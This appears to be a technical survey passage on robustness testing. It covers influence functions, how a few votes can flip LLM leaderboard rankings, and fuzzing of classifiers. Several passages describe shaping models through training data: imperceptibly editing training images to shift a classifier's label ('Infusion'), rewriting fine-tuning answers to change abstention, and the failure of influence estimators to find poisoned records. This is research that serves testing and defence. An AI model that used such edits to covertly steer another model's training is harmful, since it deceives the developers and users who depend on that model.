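*Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (Lyu and Xia, 2026) tested two systems that assign a probability to each option, TypeSafe's Jev and OpenAI's Decisions, on the same candidates in three different orders. Average accuracy did not differ significantly between orders. But with 20 candidates, changing the order changed whether the user's actual next film was in the top ten for 26.8% of users with Jev and 34.9% with Decisions. Two unrelated random rankings would disagree for 50% of users. Results were stable when the same order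 was repeated, so random variation between runs does not explain these changes.

Developers can reduce this sensitivity during training or in the model's design. *Towards Principled Learning for Re-ranking in Recommender Systems* (2025) trains a reranker to give the same result when two neighbouring candidates swap places. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) restricts which parts of an LLM's prompt can affect one another and gives the candidates a shared positional frame. With these changes, candidate order had almost no effect on the ranking on film and book data, and accuracy was competitive. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) lists other repairs, including combining the results of several runs and correcting the scores for position.

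None of these repairs protects against errors in the user's history. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (2025) proposes cleaning the history before it reaches the LLM, because retraining the model takes too long. The method builds graphs of items from other users' histories, uses the graphs to find items that look out of place, and corrects the prompt. It could also mistake a genuine but unusual interest for an error, so a tester should check whether the cleaning makes recommendations worse for people with uncommon tastes.

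## Ranking training records by first-order influence

CASPER's score doesn't measure how strongly a change affects the records it reaches. Influence functions estimate an effect's strength by using calculus to find how fast a chosen result, such as the slope of a fitted line, changes with one record's weight.

Statisticians use these estimates to look for small groups of records whose removal would reverse a conclusion. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households) that covered more than 16,500 households. In 2020, Broderick and colleagues showed that removing 15 of these households reverses the trial's result. Testing every group of 16 households would take more than 10⁴⁶ years at one second per group, so Broderick and colleagues ranked the households by influence instead.

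### From weights to a ranking

A record with a weight of 1 counts in full, and setting its weight to 0 deletes it. Refitting the model for every combination of weights would take too long. An influence function measures how fast the result changes with a record's weight when all the weights are 1. Extending that rate in a straight line to a weight of 0 gives a first-order estimate of the effect of deleting the record, which ignores any curve in how the result changes.

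The simplest example is a line through the origin, y = θx. With a weight wₙ on each record, least squares gives the slope

θ = Σ wₙxₙyₙ / Σ wₙxₙ²

Differentiating with respect to one weight, and then setting all the weights to 1, gives that record's influence score:

scoreₙ = ∂θ/∂wₙ = [xₙ / Σx²] × [yₙ − θxₙ]

The left bracket is a leverage term, which is large for points far from x = 0. These points can tilt the line more easily. The right bracket is the residual, the vertical distance between the point and the line. A record needs both to get a high score. A distant point that lies exactly on the line scores 0, and so does a point at x = 0, however far above the line it is.

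With several explanatory variables, the leverage term for coefficient p is the pth entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹xₙ, where X is the table of explanatory variables with one row per record. The residual term is unchanged.

Deleting a record lowers its weight by 1, so the predicted change in the slope is minus its score. For a group, the predicted change is minus the sum of the scores. To push a positive slope as low as possible by dropping m records, a tester therefore picks the m highest scores. Broderick and colleagues named this method the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP). With a final check added, it has five steps:

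1. Fit the model to all the data.
2. Compute every record's score.
3. Sort the scores and select the m highest.
4. Subtract their sum from the original result to predict the new one.
5. Drop the selected records and refit the model to find the true result.

The method adds the records' scores together, so sorting the records can replace a search through all the combinations. The method cannot account for cases where two records' joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

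The same steps work for any model fitted by minimising a smooth error. The general score is minus the inverse Hessian times the gradient of the record's error. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the total error, and it measures how sharply that error curves around the fitted parameters. For the line through the origin, it is Σx².

### Changing first place with two votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied AMIP to leaderboards of language models. One of them, Chatbot Arena, shows visitors two models' answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. It then converts the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor i a score θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

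P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring model's chance to 73%. The fitting program chooses the scores that make the votes most probable. It counts each tie as one win and one loss, and each decisive vote as two wins.

A ranking changes in jumps, so Huang, Shen and colleagues work with the gap between two models' scores, which changes smoothly. The top k models can change only if a model inside the group falls behind one outside it. Their program takes each such pair, starting with the smallest gap, and scores every vote in the dataset by its influence on that gap. It drops the votes whose removal should narrow the gap most, refits the whole leaderboard, and checks whether the two models have swapped places. It stops at the first confirmed swap.

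The Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression, so a vote's score is again a leverage term times a residual. The residual is now the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted probability of a win, so it is large in magnitude when a leading model loses to a weak one. Huang, Shen and colleagues print the score with an extra factor, p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Their general formula doesn't produce this factor. If their program includes it, the search may have missed smaller sets of votes, but the refits confirm the swaps it found.

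The table shows how many votes or games the program dropped to change first place. It includes two sports datasets for comparison.

| Dataset | Judge | Dropped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
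| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Refitting the model confirmed the change in all nine cases. Checking both first place and the top five took less than three minutes on a laptop for a dataset of about 50,000 votes.

Both of the Chatbot Arena votes were defeats of GPT-4-0125-preview by much lower-ranked models. In one, a user who wanted to make Python classes installable with the `pip` tool preferred the answer from Vicuna-13b, which broke off before the end. In the other, a student looking for challenging C++ projects preferred a list from Stripedhyena-nous-7b that consisted mostly of general AI applications. GPT-5.1, which the researchers asked to compare the answers, disagreed with both votes. Without these two defeats, GPT-4-0125-preview rose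 from second place to first, above GPT-4-1106-preview. (The paper describes the swap in both directions, but removing a model's defeats can only help that model.)

Other pairs of votes may have the same effect. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the names of the two competitors and the result, so any other defeat of GPT-4-0125-preview by Vicuna-13b would have the same influence score. The prompts had no effect on the ranking, so a developer who reads them to find a cause will see only examples of the type of vote that matters.

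Random deletion rarely changed the leader. Huang, Shen and colleagues dropped a random 1% of each dataset 100 times. In the human-judged Chatbot Arena data, where 1% is about 575 votes, the leader changed in 23 of the 100 trials. Dropping less than 1% can also change the leader in five other datasets in the table, but none of the random trials on those datasets did.

The top two models in Chatbot Arena had almost the same score, which explains much of the ranking's fragility. When the researchers removed every vote involving the second-placed model, the program had to drop 38 votes to change the leader. When they also removed the third, fourth and fifth models, it had to drop 63. Swapping two near-identical versions of GPT-4 does little harm by itself, but it would matter to a company that bought whichever model ranked first.

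Even 63 votes are only 0.1% of the data, far less than the 2.7% for human-judged MT-bench. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged the answers to 80 carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, which may leave wider gaps between them. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

Chatbot Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking, in which models share a place if their confidence intervals overlap. Dropping 29 votes changed which models were in first place in this ranking. A confidence interval describes how much a score would vary across random samples of votes, so it can be narrow even when a few votes in the actual sample decide the order.

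A tester could treat a recommender's lists in the same way. A top-ten list also changes in jumps, but the gap between the predicted ratings of a user's tenth and eleventh films changes smoothly. For each user, the tester could rank the training ratings by their influence on that gap to find the ones that could most easily change the list.

### A prediction that is wrong by a factor of 21

Suppose a dataset has ten points at (1, −1) and two at (10, 1.2), and a tester fits a line through the origin. The slope is

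θ = (10 × −1 + 2 × 12) / (10 × 1 + 2 × 100) = 14 / 210 = 0.067

The ten nearby points alone would give a slope of −1, so the two distant points make the fitted slope positive. Each distant point has a residual of 1.2 − 0.667 = 0.533 and a score of 10 × 0.533 / 210 = 0.0254. Each nearby point has a score of −0.005. AMIP therefore selects the right two points, and predicts that dropping them will lower the slope from 0.067 to 0.016.

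The refit gives −1. A tester who relied on the prediction would have reported that the slope stays positive.

The error comes from the denominator, Σx². The two distant points contribute 200 of its 210, so deleting them leaves 10. First-order influence still divides by 210, so it predicts a change of 0.051 when the true change is 1.067, 21 times as large.

Here the ranking was right and only the predicted size of the change was wrong, so refitting was enough to find the reversal. A program that refits only when a reversal is predicted, to save time, would have missed it.

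The ranking can also be wrong. Huang, Burt and colleagues scattered 1,000 points around a line with a slope of −1 and added an outlier at (1,000,000, 1,000,000), which a scatter plot would have revealed immediately. The slope with all the data was almost 1, and removing the outlier would have made it almost −1. But the outlier pulled the line so close to itself that its residual was tiny. AMIP selected an ordinary point as the most damaging one to drop, and refitting without that point did not change the slope's sign. They prove that an outlier's influence score shrinks towards zero as the point moves further away.

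### How records hide each other

In the example with 12 points, deleting one distant point lowers the slope from 0.067 to 0.018. Deleting the other as well lowers it to −1. Each distant point looks fairly unimportant while the other holds the line in place, an effect statisticians call masking.

Masking can defeat even a method that uses the exact effect of deleting each record by itself. If the two distant points are at (100, 100), the slope is 0.999 with both and 0.998 with either one. Adding the two separate effects gives a predicted slope of 0.997 after both deletions, while the true slope is again −1. Huang, Burt and colleagues prove more generally that as two such points move outwards together, the sum of their separate effects approaches zero, whatever their joint effect is.

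The usual remedy is greedy removal, in which the tester refits the model and recomputes all the effects after each deletion. Once the first distant point is gone, the tester can see how important the second one is.

Huang, Burt and colleagues compared greedy removal with adding up the effects of individual records. They estimated each effect either by the influence score or by the exact effect of deleting that one record, which a shortcut formula gives for linear regression. They used three artificial datasets and three real ones. In each, dropping at most 1% of the records can reverse the sign of a coefficient. A method passed if dropping the records it chose and refitting reversed the sign. The times in the table are for a separate artificial dataset with 75,000 records and 50 variables.

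| Method | Tests passed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Add influence scores (AMIP) | 1 of 6 | 0.03 seconds |
| Add exact single effects | 2 of 6 | 0.05 seconds |
| Greedy, influence scores | 5 of 6 | 63 seconds |
| Greedy, exact single effects | 6 of 6 | 76 seconds |

Greedy removal with influence scores failed only on the single distant outlier. There the budget was one deletion, so recomputing the scores could not help. The comparison also included three optimisation programs based on methods for bounding the size of the smallest influential set. Each failed at least one test, and they were slower than greedy removal.

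One of the real datasets records the activity of two genes in 65,539 cells from the visual cortex of mice. The slope relating one gene to the other was 0.536, and removing 172 cells made it −0.003. Both greedy methods found those 172 cells, but AMIP could not reverse the sign even when allowed to remove 656. The first gene was inactive in 99.5% of the cells, so the slope depended almost entirely on the other 330 or so. While some of these remained, they could mask the effect of removing others.

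Six datasets are too few to show that greedy removal is reliable in general, and researchers have constructed artificial datasets on which it fails. Huang, Burt and colleagues found no realistic dataset on which greedy removal with exact effects failed. The leaderboard study did not use greedy removal, so a better search might change first place in MT-bench by removing fewer than 92 votes.

The best method in the table may be too slow for other kinds of model. Without the shortcut formula, finding the exact effect of deleting each record requires refitting the model once per record. On MovieLens 100k, this would take 139 days of retraining before each deletion. Greedy removal with influence scores needs only one refit per deletion, or about 20 minutes of retraining for a set of ten ratings, plus the time to compute the scores.

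### Correcting for the records that are left

A Newton step offers a cheaper correction than refitting. It uses the curvature of the error for the remaining records, whereas first-order influence uses the curvature for the full dataset. If T is the set of dropped records, the two estimates of the new parameters are:

influence estimate = θ + H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ

Newton estimate = θ + H_T⁻¹ Σ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the error on dropped record i, H is the Hessian for all the records, and H_T is the Hessian without the records in T. In the example with 12 points, the gradients sum to −10.67. Dividing this sum by H, which is 210, leads to the wrong prediction of 0.016, while dividing it by H_T, which is 10, leads to exactly −1. A Newton step is exact for least squares because the error is quadratic in the parameters.

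For other models it is only an approximation. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how the errors grow for logistic regression with n records, d parameters and k dropped records. They assume that the explanatory variables follow a bell-shaped distribution and that n is much larger than both k² and d². Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average error for a randomly chosen set is

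Newton step: kd / n²

first-order influence, when d is much larger than k: √k × d^1.5 / n²

The error of the influence estimate is then larger by a factor of about √(d/k), where d is the number of parameters and k is the number of dropped records. With 100 parameters and four dropped records, the error would be about five times as large.

A tester cares more about the most damaging sets than about random ones. For the worst set, the Newton step's error grows as (k² + kd)/n², and the gap between the two estimates grows as (k² + √k × d^1.5)/n². The Newton step is still more accurate when the model has many more parameters than there are dropped records. If the tester drops more records than the model has parameters, the k² term dominates both formulas, and the theorem no longer shows that the Newton step is better.

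The Newton step also takes more computation per candidate set, because H_T changes with each set, while a tester can invert H once and reuse it for all of them. A sensible compromise is to rank individual records by influence, use Newton steps to compare a shortlist of sets, and refit the model on the best few. For a leaderboard that can be refitted in seconds, the Newton steps may not be worth the trouble.

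### What deep networks change

The theory behind these estimates assumes that the error surface is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom. Reducing one record's weight then moves the bottom slightly, and the formula estimates how far. But a deep network's error surface has many dips and flat regions, and developers usually stop training before it reaches the bottom of a dip. Retraining without a record may lead to a different region. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists these problems, along with retraining noise and group effects, as reasons why influence functions might fail in language models.

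Researchers usually add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature so that they can invert the Hessian. Damping changes what the score estimates. The score now approximates the proximal Bregman response, which is roughly how the current network would adjust to a change in one record's weight if a penalty kept it close to its present parameters and predictions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, therefore interprets a score as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, not as a direct prediction of what retraining without that sentence would do.

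A tester may need to know what retraining would do, but the available evidence suggests that standard influence estimates predict this poorly. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining image classifiers without particular images. The comparison covered the 30 most influential images in each of three combinations of network and dataset. The standard estimates correlated weakly with the true effects, though retraining noise could explain part of the mismatch. The paper's new method, Diff-In, follows a record's effect through the steps of training and does not assume that the error is bowl-shaped. Its estimates were closer to the true effects in all three cases.

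The size of the Hessian is another obstacle. For a network with 100 million parameters, it has 10¹⁶ entries, too many to store, let alone invert, so practical methods approximate it. K-FAC, one of the more faithful approximations, treats the layers separately and breaks each layer's part of the Hessian into smaller matrices. TracIn, at the other extreme, ignores curvature and compares gradients directly.

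Sindlinger and colleagues tested three such approximations on language models that they trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and trained one model with the sentences containing it and one without, to confirm that the model had learned the property from those sentences. They then computed influence scores for test examples with the property and checked whether the sentences ranked highly. To reduce computation, they scored a sample of about five million sentences.

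On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant to the test examples, but many did not contain the property itself. The number that did, and the way the others were relevant, varied with the property, model size and approximation. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time.

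Influence scores can also miss deliberately corrupted records. *Delta-Influence*, which proposes a method for finding poisoned training data, reports that two leading estimators often fail to trace a model's abnormal behaviour to the records that caused it.

### Groups of similar records

Summing the scores is also unreliable in deep networks. Two nearly identical training examples may both have high scores, but adding both to the training data has little more effect than adding one, so the sum overestimates their combined effect. When a tester deletes both examples, the sum underestimates the effect, because deleting either one alone changes little while the other remains.

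Choosing training examples by their influence scores can work worse than choosing them at random. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples and measured its average score on seven tasks. The model scored 63.0 with randomly chosen examples and 57.3 with the examples that had the most favourable influence scores. The worst result was on school mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 47% to 19%. In smaller experiments on images, the top-ranked examples came from only a few of the classes, so the model had little chance to learn the others.

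Their correction adds a second term to the estimate:

predicted change in f = first-order sum + ½ δᵀH_f δ

The target function f is whatever the tester wants to measure, δ is the total parameter shift that first-order influence predicts for the group, and H_f is the curvature of f. The extra term expands into a value for each pair of records, which is positive when the two shift the parameters in similar directions. Using this estimate to choose records one at a time, which gives less weight to records similar to those already chosen, raised the average score to 66.9.

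The correction also improved predictions of the effect of removing groups of training records. On six combinations of dataset and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to a small image network, it brought the predicted ranking of groups closer to the ranking found by retraining. The rank correlation rose by up to 0.67.

This correction would not have helped with the 12 points. The target function there is the slope itself, which has no curvature, so the extra term is zero and the prediction stays at 0.016. Heo and colleagues correct for how the result responds to a shift in the parameters, while a Newton step corrects the size of the shift. A difficult case may need both, but Heo and colleagues found that an earlier method for improving the shift was unstable on more complicated models.

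### Choosing edits to language-model training data

Influence scores that poorly predict the effect of deleting a training record can still help in choosing which records to change in other ways. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to choose which fine-tuning examples to alter for four open language models with one to seven billion parameters. They aimed to change abstention, a model's tendency to decline a question that has no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world.

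For each model, the researchers ranked the fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on abstention and selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. One example that was estimated to encourage abstention asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and its answer explained that a fictional character doesn't have one. The researchers then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. They retrained each model from the same starting point, with the examples in a fixed order, and made the same changes to randomly selected examples for comparison.

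Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Other weights did not help. But replacing the answers with refusals consistently increased abstention, and replacing them with attempts to answer reduced it. Both effects were much larger than those from rewriting randomly selected examples.

The comparison with random examples matters most to a tester. An influence function predicts what happens when a record's weight changes slightly. It does not directly predict the effect of rewriting an answer, but the ranking still identified examples worth rewriting. A surrogate that fails for deletions may therefore be useful for edits. However, judging the method requires more than one model. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that on Gemma3-4B, one of the four models, rewriting the examples that should have discouraged abstention did not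 produce the largest final change.

Influence functions can also suggest how to edit a record. Differentiating the score with respect to the record's contents, such as the pixels of an image, shows which small changes would most affect the result. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this for an image classifier. For each combination of 200 test images and ten possible labels, they imperceptibly altered 100 of the 45,000 training images, then repeated the last of the ten passes through the training data. The probability of the chosen label rose in all 2,000 experiments. The chosen label was the classifier's first choice in 10% of experiments before the edits, as it had to be with all ten labels tried on every image, and in 37% afterward. Random noise of the same size had much less effect, so the direction of the edits mattered.

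The results on language were weaker. Text consists of separate words, so a program cannot change it by tiny amounts as it can a pixel, and the influence estimates were also less accurate. In preliminary experiments on a small model trained on children's stories, the edits shifted the probabilities of particular words and changed some predictions. In a related test on simple ciphers, it was hard to change answers the model was already confident about. Rosser and colleagues found that the method worked best when it strengthened something the model had already learned.

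This check is also weaker than the refits in the leaderboard study because it repeats only the last part of training. After nine passes through the original images, the network starts that part close to the parameters at which the researchers computed the influence scores, where a first-order estimate should be most accurate. Training from scratch on the altered data could proceed differently, and a developer who retrains that way every night would need to test that case.

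## Guiding changes to the inputs of a trained model

When a tester changes a trained model's inputs instead of its training data, each trial requires only one run of the model, which may take a few milliseconds for a small classifier. There is also no retraining noise, because the same trained model produces the outputs before and after the change.

Random search is harder to beat, however, when each trial is quick. Shriver and colleagues spent two minutes retraining a recommender for each trial, so the three seconds AMA took to choose its ratings hardly mattered. If a classifier answers in three milliseconds, random search can run a thousand trials in the three seconds such a guide takes.

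Changing inputs also creates a new source of error. If a tester alters a handwritten 3 and the classifier answers 8, the tester normally counts a failure, assuming the image still shows a 3. That failure is false if the alteration has turned the image into an 8.

### Mutating what an explanation highlights

A local explanation scores each part of an input by how much it affected the model's answer. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) uses these scores to choose where to mutate the input.

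LIME explains a model's prediction for a single input by building a surrogate model around that input. To explain the label a classifier gave a film review, LIME makes many copies of the review with some words removed, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the remaining words. The fitted weights estimate how much each word moved the output towards positive or negative.

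Chen and colleagues also tried three gradient-based methods that don't fit a surrogate. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input, Integrated Gradients adds them up over scaled copies, and Grad-CAM++ draws a heatmap from a late layer of an image network.

XMutant does not alter pixels directly. It alters a description of the input that a person could also edit, such as the words of a review or the curves that make up a digit. Mutating a digit takes six steps:

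1. Convert the image into curves, whose shape depends on a set of control points (13 for one handwritten 3).
2. Compute a heatmap showing which pixels affected the classifier's answer most.
3. Group the pixels around the control points and give each control point a weight.
4. Pick a control point at random, with heavier points more likely.
5. Move it towards the hottest part of its group.
6. Redraw the digit and run the classifier. If the answer is wrong, save the digit; otherwise return to step 2 with the altered version.

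The weight of control point k adds up the heat H of the pixels in its group, and counts distant pixels for less:

wₖ = Σ H(p) / max(1, distance from p to k)

A pixel with a heat of 0.8 that lies two pixels away therefore adds 0.4.

For reviews, XMutant either replaces a word with a synonym or adds a synonym beside it, as when "promptly" becomes "promptly and quickly". LIME and Integrated Gradients show whether each word counts for or against the model's current verdict, so when XMutant uses either method, it adds synonyms only to words that count against that verdict.

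The third target is a lane-keeping system in a driving simulator, where the input is a road. XMutant finds the stretch where the heatmaps change most from one camera frame to the next, a pattern that earlier work had linked to poor driving. It then shifts the road sideways there by half the road's width.

The random baseline was the mutation method from DeepJanus, an earlier tool. It makes changes of the same kinds and size, but chooses their place and direction at random. The table gives the share of inputs for which each search had found a failure, meaning a wrong answer or a car that left the road.

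| Target | Guide | Mutations per input | Guided | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (174) | LIME | 100 | 76% | 32% |
| Reviews (174) | Integrated Gradients | 100 | 76% | 32% |
| Reviews (174) | SmoothGrad | 100 | 55% | 32% |
| Digits (1,977) | SmoothGrad, place and direction | 200 | 77% | 15% |
| Digits (1,977) | SmoothGrad, place only | 200 | 24% | 15% |
| Roads (55) | Grad-CAM++, place only | 10 | 75% | 51% |

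On digits, most of the gain came from guiding the direction of the change, but direction had no consistent effect on roads. With Grad-CAM++, bending the road towards the side that received less attention raised the failure rate from 75%, the rate for a random direction, to 87%. Bending it towards the side that received more attention left the rate at 75%.

Guided search needed fewer simulator runs than random search on the roads, but it did not find many more failures overall. Random search had also reached 95% after 40 mutations. Chen and colleagues compared the driving before and after 6,622 mutations for each method. A typical random mutation left driving quality about the same, while guided mutations tended to make it worse.

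### The cost of the guide

The table compares equal numbers of mutations, but a guided mutation takes longer. With LIME, each one took about 238 times as long as a random one, because LIME has to run the classifier on many copies of the review. In the time one LIME-guided mutation takes, random search could use its entire budget of 100 mutations twice and find failures for 32% of the reviews.

The gradient methods still found failures for more inputs than random search did in the same amount of time. For movie reviews, 40 mutations guided by Integrated Gradients took as long as 99 random ones and found failures for 57% of the reviews, compared with 32% for random search. For digits, 200 mutations guided by SmoothGrad took as long as 374 random ones and found failures for 77% of the images, compared with less than 35% for random search.

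Guides that chose only where to change the input were less reliable. Chen and colleagues tested six of them on digits and, after adjusting for time, found that three were slower than random search at finding failures. In the driving simulator, computing the explanations added less than a fifth to the time per trial because the simulation itself was slow.

Chen and colleagues point out that the explanations don't have to be fully accurate. A misleading heatmap only wastes trials, as does an inaccurate influence score for a recommender.

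### Searching a salient region with a Gaussian process

Earlier trials affect XMutant's guide only through the altered input. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) presents BayesWarp, which fits a surrogate to the results of earlier trials and uses it to choose the next trial.

It first selects the part of the image it may change. It keeps the hottest 10% of pixels in a saliency map (a heatmap like those above), discards small isolated patches, draws a box around each remaining patch, and merges boxes that overlap or lie close together. It then keeps the boxes with the most total heat, up to 60% of the image.

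Searching every pixel in the region separately would take too many trials, so BayesWarp lays a coarse grid over the region and uses one number per cell for how much to brighten or darken it, blending smoothly between cells. The grid is four by four for ImageNet photographs and a single cell for handwritten digits.

Each trial gets a score that compares the classifier's confidence in the original answer, C₀, with its confidence in a chosen alternative, C₁:

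f = λC₁ − (1 − λ)C₀, where λ = C₁ / (C₁ + C₀)

Substituting λ into the first formula gives f = C₁ − C₀, so the score is just the difference between the two confidences. When it rises above zero, the classifier's answer has changed. Duan and colleagues, however, describe λ as an adaptive weight that gradually shifts the search from weakening the original answer to strengthening the alternative.

The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts the score of an untried change and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction. It assumes that similar changes have similar scores. After one trial with score y, its prediction μ and uncertainty σ for another change are

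μ = m + r(y − m)

σ = s√(1 − r²)

Here m is the score expected before any trials, s is the uncertainty about it, and r is the correlation between the scores of the two changes. The correlation is 1 for identical changes and falls towards 0 as the two changes become less alike.

The acquisition rule then picks the candidate with the highest value of μ + κσ. Raising κ shifts the choice from changes that the surrogate predicts will score well towards changes whose predicted scores are more uncertain. Suppose m is −0.5, s is 0.3, and the one change tried so far scored −0.1.

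| Candidate | r | μ | σ | μ + σ | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, close to the tried change | 0.9 | −0.14 | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| B, further away | 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.26 | −0.04 | 0.22 |
| C, unrelated | 0 | −0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

With κ = 1, the value BayesWarp uses, the rule picks A. With κ = 2, it picks B, which has a worse predicted score but could turn out much better. The tester then runs the chosen change on the real classifier, adds the result to the data and updates the surrogate.

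With more trials, the same calculation uses matrices, and the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of trials. BayesWarp therefore uses an approximation that summarises the trials with 64 to 256 representative points. At each step, it uses the surrogate to score 32 randomly generated candidates and runs only the best one on the classifier. If the score hardly improves, it adds random noise to the image. It keeps searching after a failure. When it uses up the budget for one alternative answer, it starts again from the original image and aims for another.

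### What BayesWarp found

Duan and colleagues tested six image classifiers, using 100 correctly classified images per dataset and 10,000 mutations per image. They compared BayesWarp with ADAPT, SUNTest and NSGen, three tools guided by the activity of a network's neurons. Not every tool ran on every dataset.

On two small digit classifiers, BayesWarp guided by SmoothGrad changed the answer for 47% and 49% of the images, compared with 21% and 24% for ADAPT. On the four larger networks, BayesWarp and NSGen both changed the answer for every image, but BayesWarp found 15% to 29% more failures in total.

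A version of BayesWarp without the Gaussian process surrogate chose changes at random inside the same salient region, with the same budget. For ResNet18, one of the larger networks, the average number of failures found fell from 5,265 to 263, which suggests a twentyfold advantage from the surrogate.

That figure needs an independent check. For all six networks, the random version had exactly 5% as many failures as the guided version, to the last digit printed. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to give the same ratio each time, and the study does not explain the match.

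When the surrogate searched the whole image instead of only the region, the number of failures fell by 40% to 53%, depending on the network, and the altered images were less like the originals. Restricting the search therefore seems to help in both respects, though the study did not test random changes to the whole image.

### Weighting several guides by reliability

No single guide suits every system, so a tester may want to combine several. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines guides for neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network recognises symbols and a program or set of rules reasons about them. In one task, a network reads the digits in a picture of a sudoku and a solver completes the grid. A tiny change in the picture may make the network misread a digit, which can ruin the whole solution.

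Their fuzzer, NSAI-Fuzz, works in rounds. It mutates up to eight parent inputs, runs every valid mutant on the target, and selects eight mutants as the next parents. Five signals can guide the selection:

- Boundary pressure is the score of the best wrong answer minus the score of the right one.
- Grounding uncertainty measures how unsure the system is about which symbols it sees.
- Representation drift measures how far its internal state has moved from the state for the original input.
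- Constraint violation measures how badly the symbols break the rules, such as two 5s in one sudoku row.
- Novelty measures how different the internal state is from those of earlier parents.

The fuzzer ranks the mutants on each signal and uses a weighted average of the ranks to choose which mutants the next round will build on. It has to run each mutant to compute the signals, so they don't reduce the number of runs in the current round. BayesWarp, by contrast, uses its surrogate to reject 31 of every 32 candidates without running them.

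One adaptive policy weights each signal by its reliability. It uses calibration runs with randomly chosen parents to measure A, the probability that the signal ranks a failing mutant above a passing one. It then multiplies the signal's starting weight by e³ᵘ, where u = 2A − 1 (or 0 if that is negative), and rescales the weights to add up to 1. A signal that ranks 75% of such pairs correctly has u = 0.5, so its starting weight is multiplied by about 4.5 before rescaling, compared with 1 for a signal no better than chance. The other adaptive policy recalculates the weights every round from the current mutants, using a small model trained on calibration runs.

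Wen and colleagues tested nine combinations of four systems and four tasks. For each combination, they took 20 correctly solved inputs and allowed each policy 256 mutants per input. They repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows the share of mutants that produced a wrong answer, averaged over the nine combinations.

| Policy | How it chooses parents | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | 3.2% |
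| Uniform | Five signals with equal weights | 12.5% |
| Fixed | Five signals with weights set in advance | 13.9% |
| Boundary only | Boundary pressure alone | 15.1% |
| Contextual | Weights recalculated each round | 16.1% |
| Reliability | Weights set by calibration | 16.2% |

Most of the gain came from having any guidance at all. Replacing random selection with equal weights added 9.4 percentage points, choosing the weights by hand added 1.3 more, and adjusting them for reliability added another 2.3. The adaptive policies also had the benefit of the calibration runs, which did not count towards the 256 mutants.

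Boundary pressure alone did better than the fixed mixture in six of the nine combinations and came within about one point of the best policy on average. It works because, when a system picks the answer with the highest score, boundary pressure is positive exactly when the answer is wrong. In five of the nine combinations, the learned weights imply that it separated failing from passing mutants almost perfectly.

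A fuzzer that selects for boundary pressure therefore keeps its failures as parents, and their mutants will often fail too, each adding to the failure rate. This may explain much of the difference in failure rate from random selection, because guidance helped little in finding the first failure. Random selection needed only 8% more runs than the reliability policy to find one, and took 26% less time because it had no signals to compute.

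Removing duplicates would make the comparison fairer. Wen and colleagues did this for the adaptive policies and five fuzzers designed for neural networks, but not for random selection. When they counted each wrong answer only once per original input, the reliability policy found 1.9 times as many failures as TensorFuzz, the best of those five, down from 2.7 times with duplicates included.

A tester who only wants to know whether an input can fail would therefore gain little from this kind of guidance. It is more useful for collecting many failures to study or train on.

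### Rewarding new activity instead of effect

Coverage-guided fuzzing, the usual approach for neural networks, looks for inputs that cause new activity inside the network. The simplest measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose activation has passed a threshold on at least one test input. A finer measure, k-multisection coverage, divides each neuron's normal range into k sections and counts how many the tests have reached. The fuzzer keeps a mutated input if it increases the measure, even if the model's output has hardly changed.

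According to Guo and colleagues, who surveyed 89 studies, this approach assumes that higher coverage makes errors more likely to appear. They list the relationship between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

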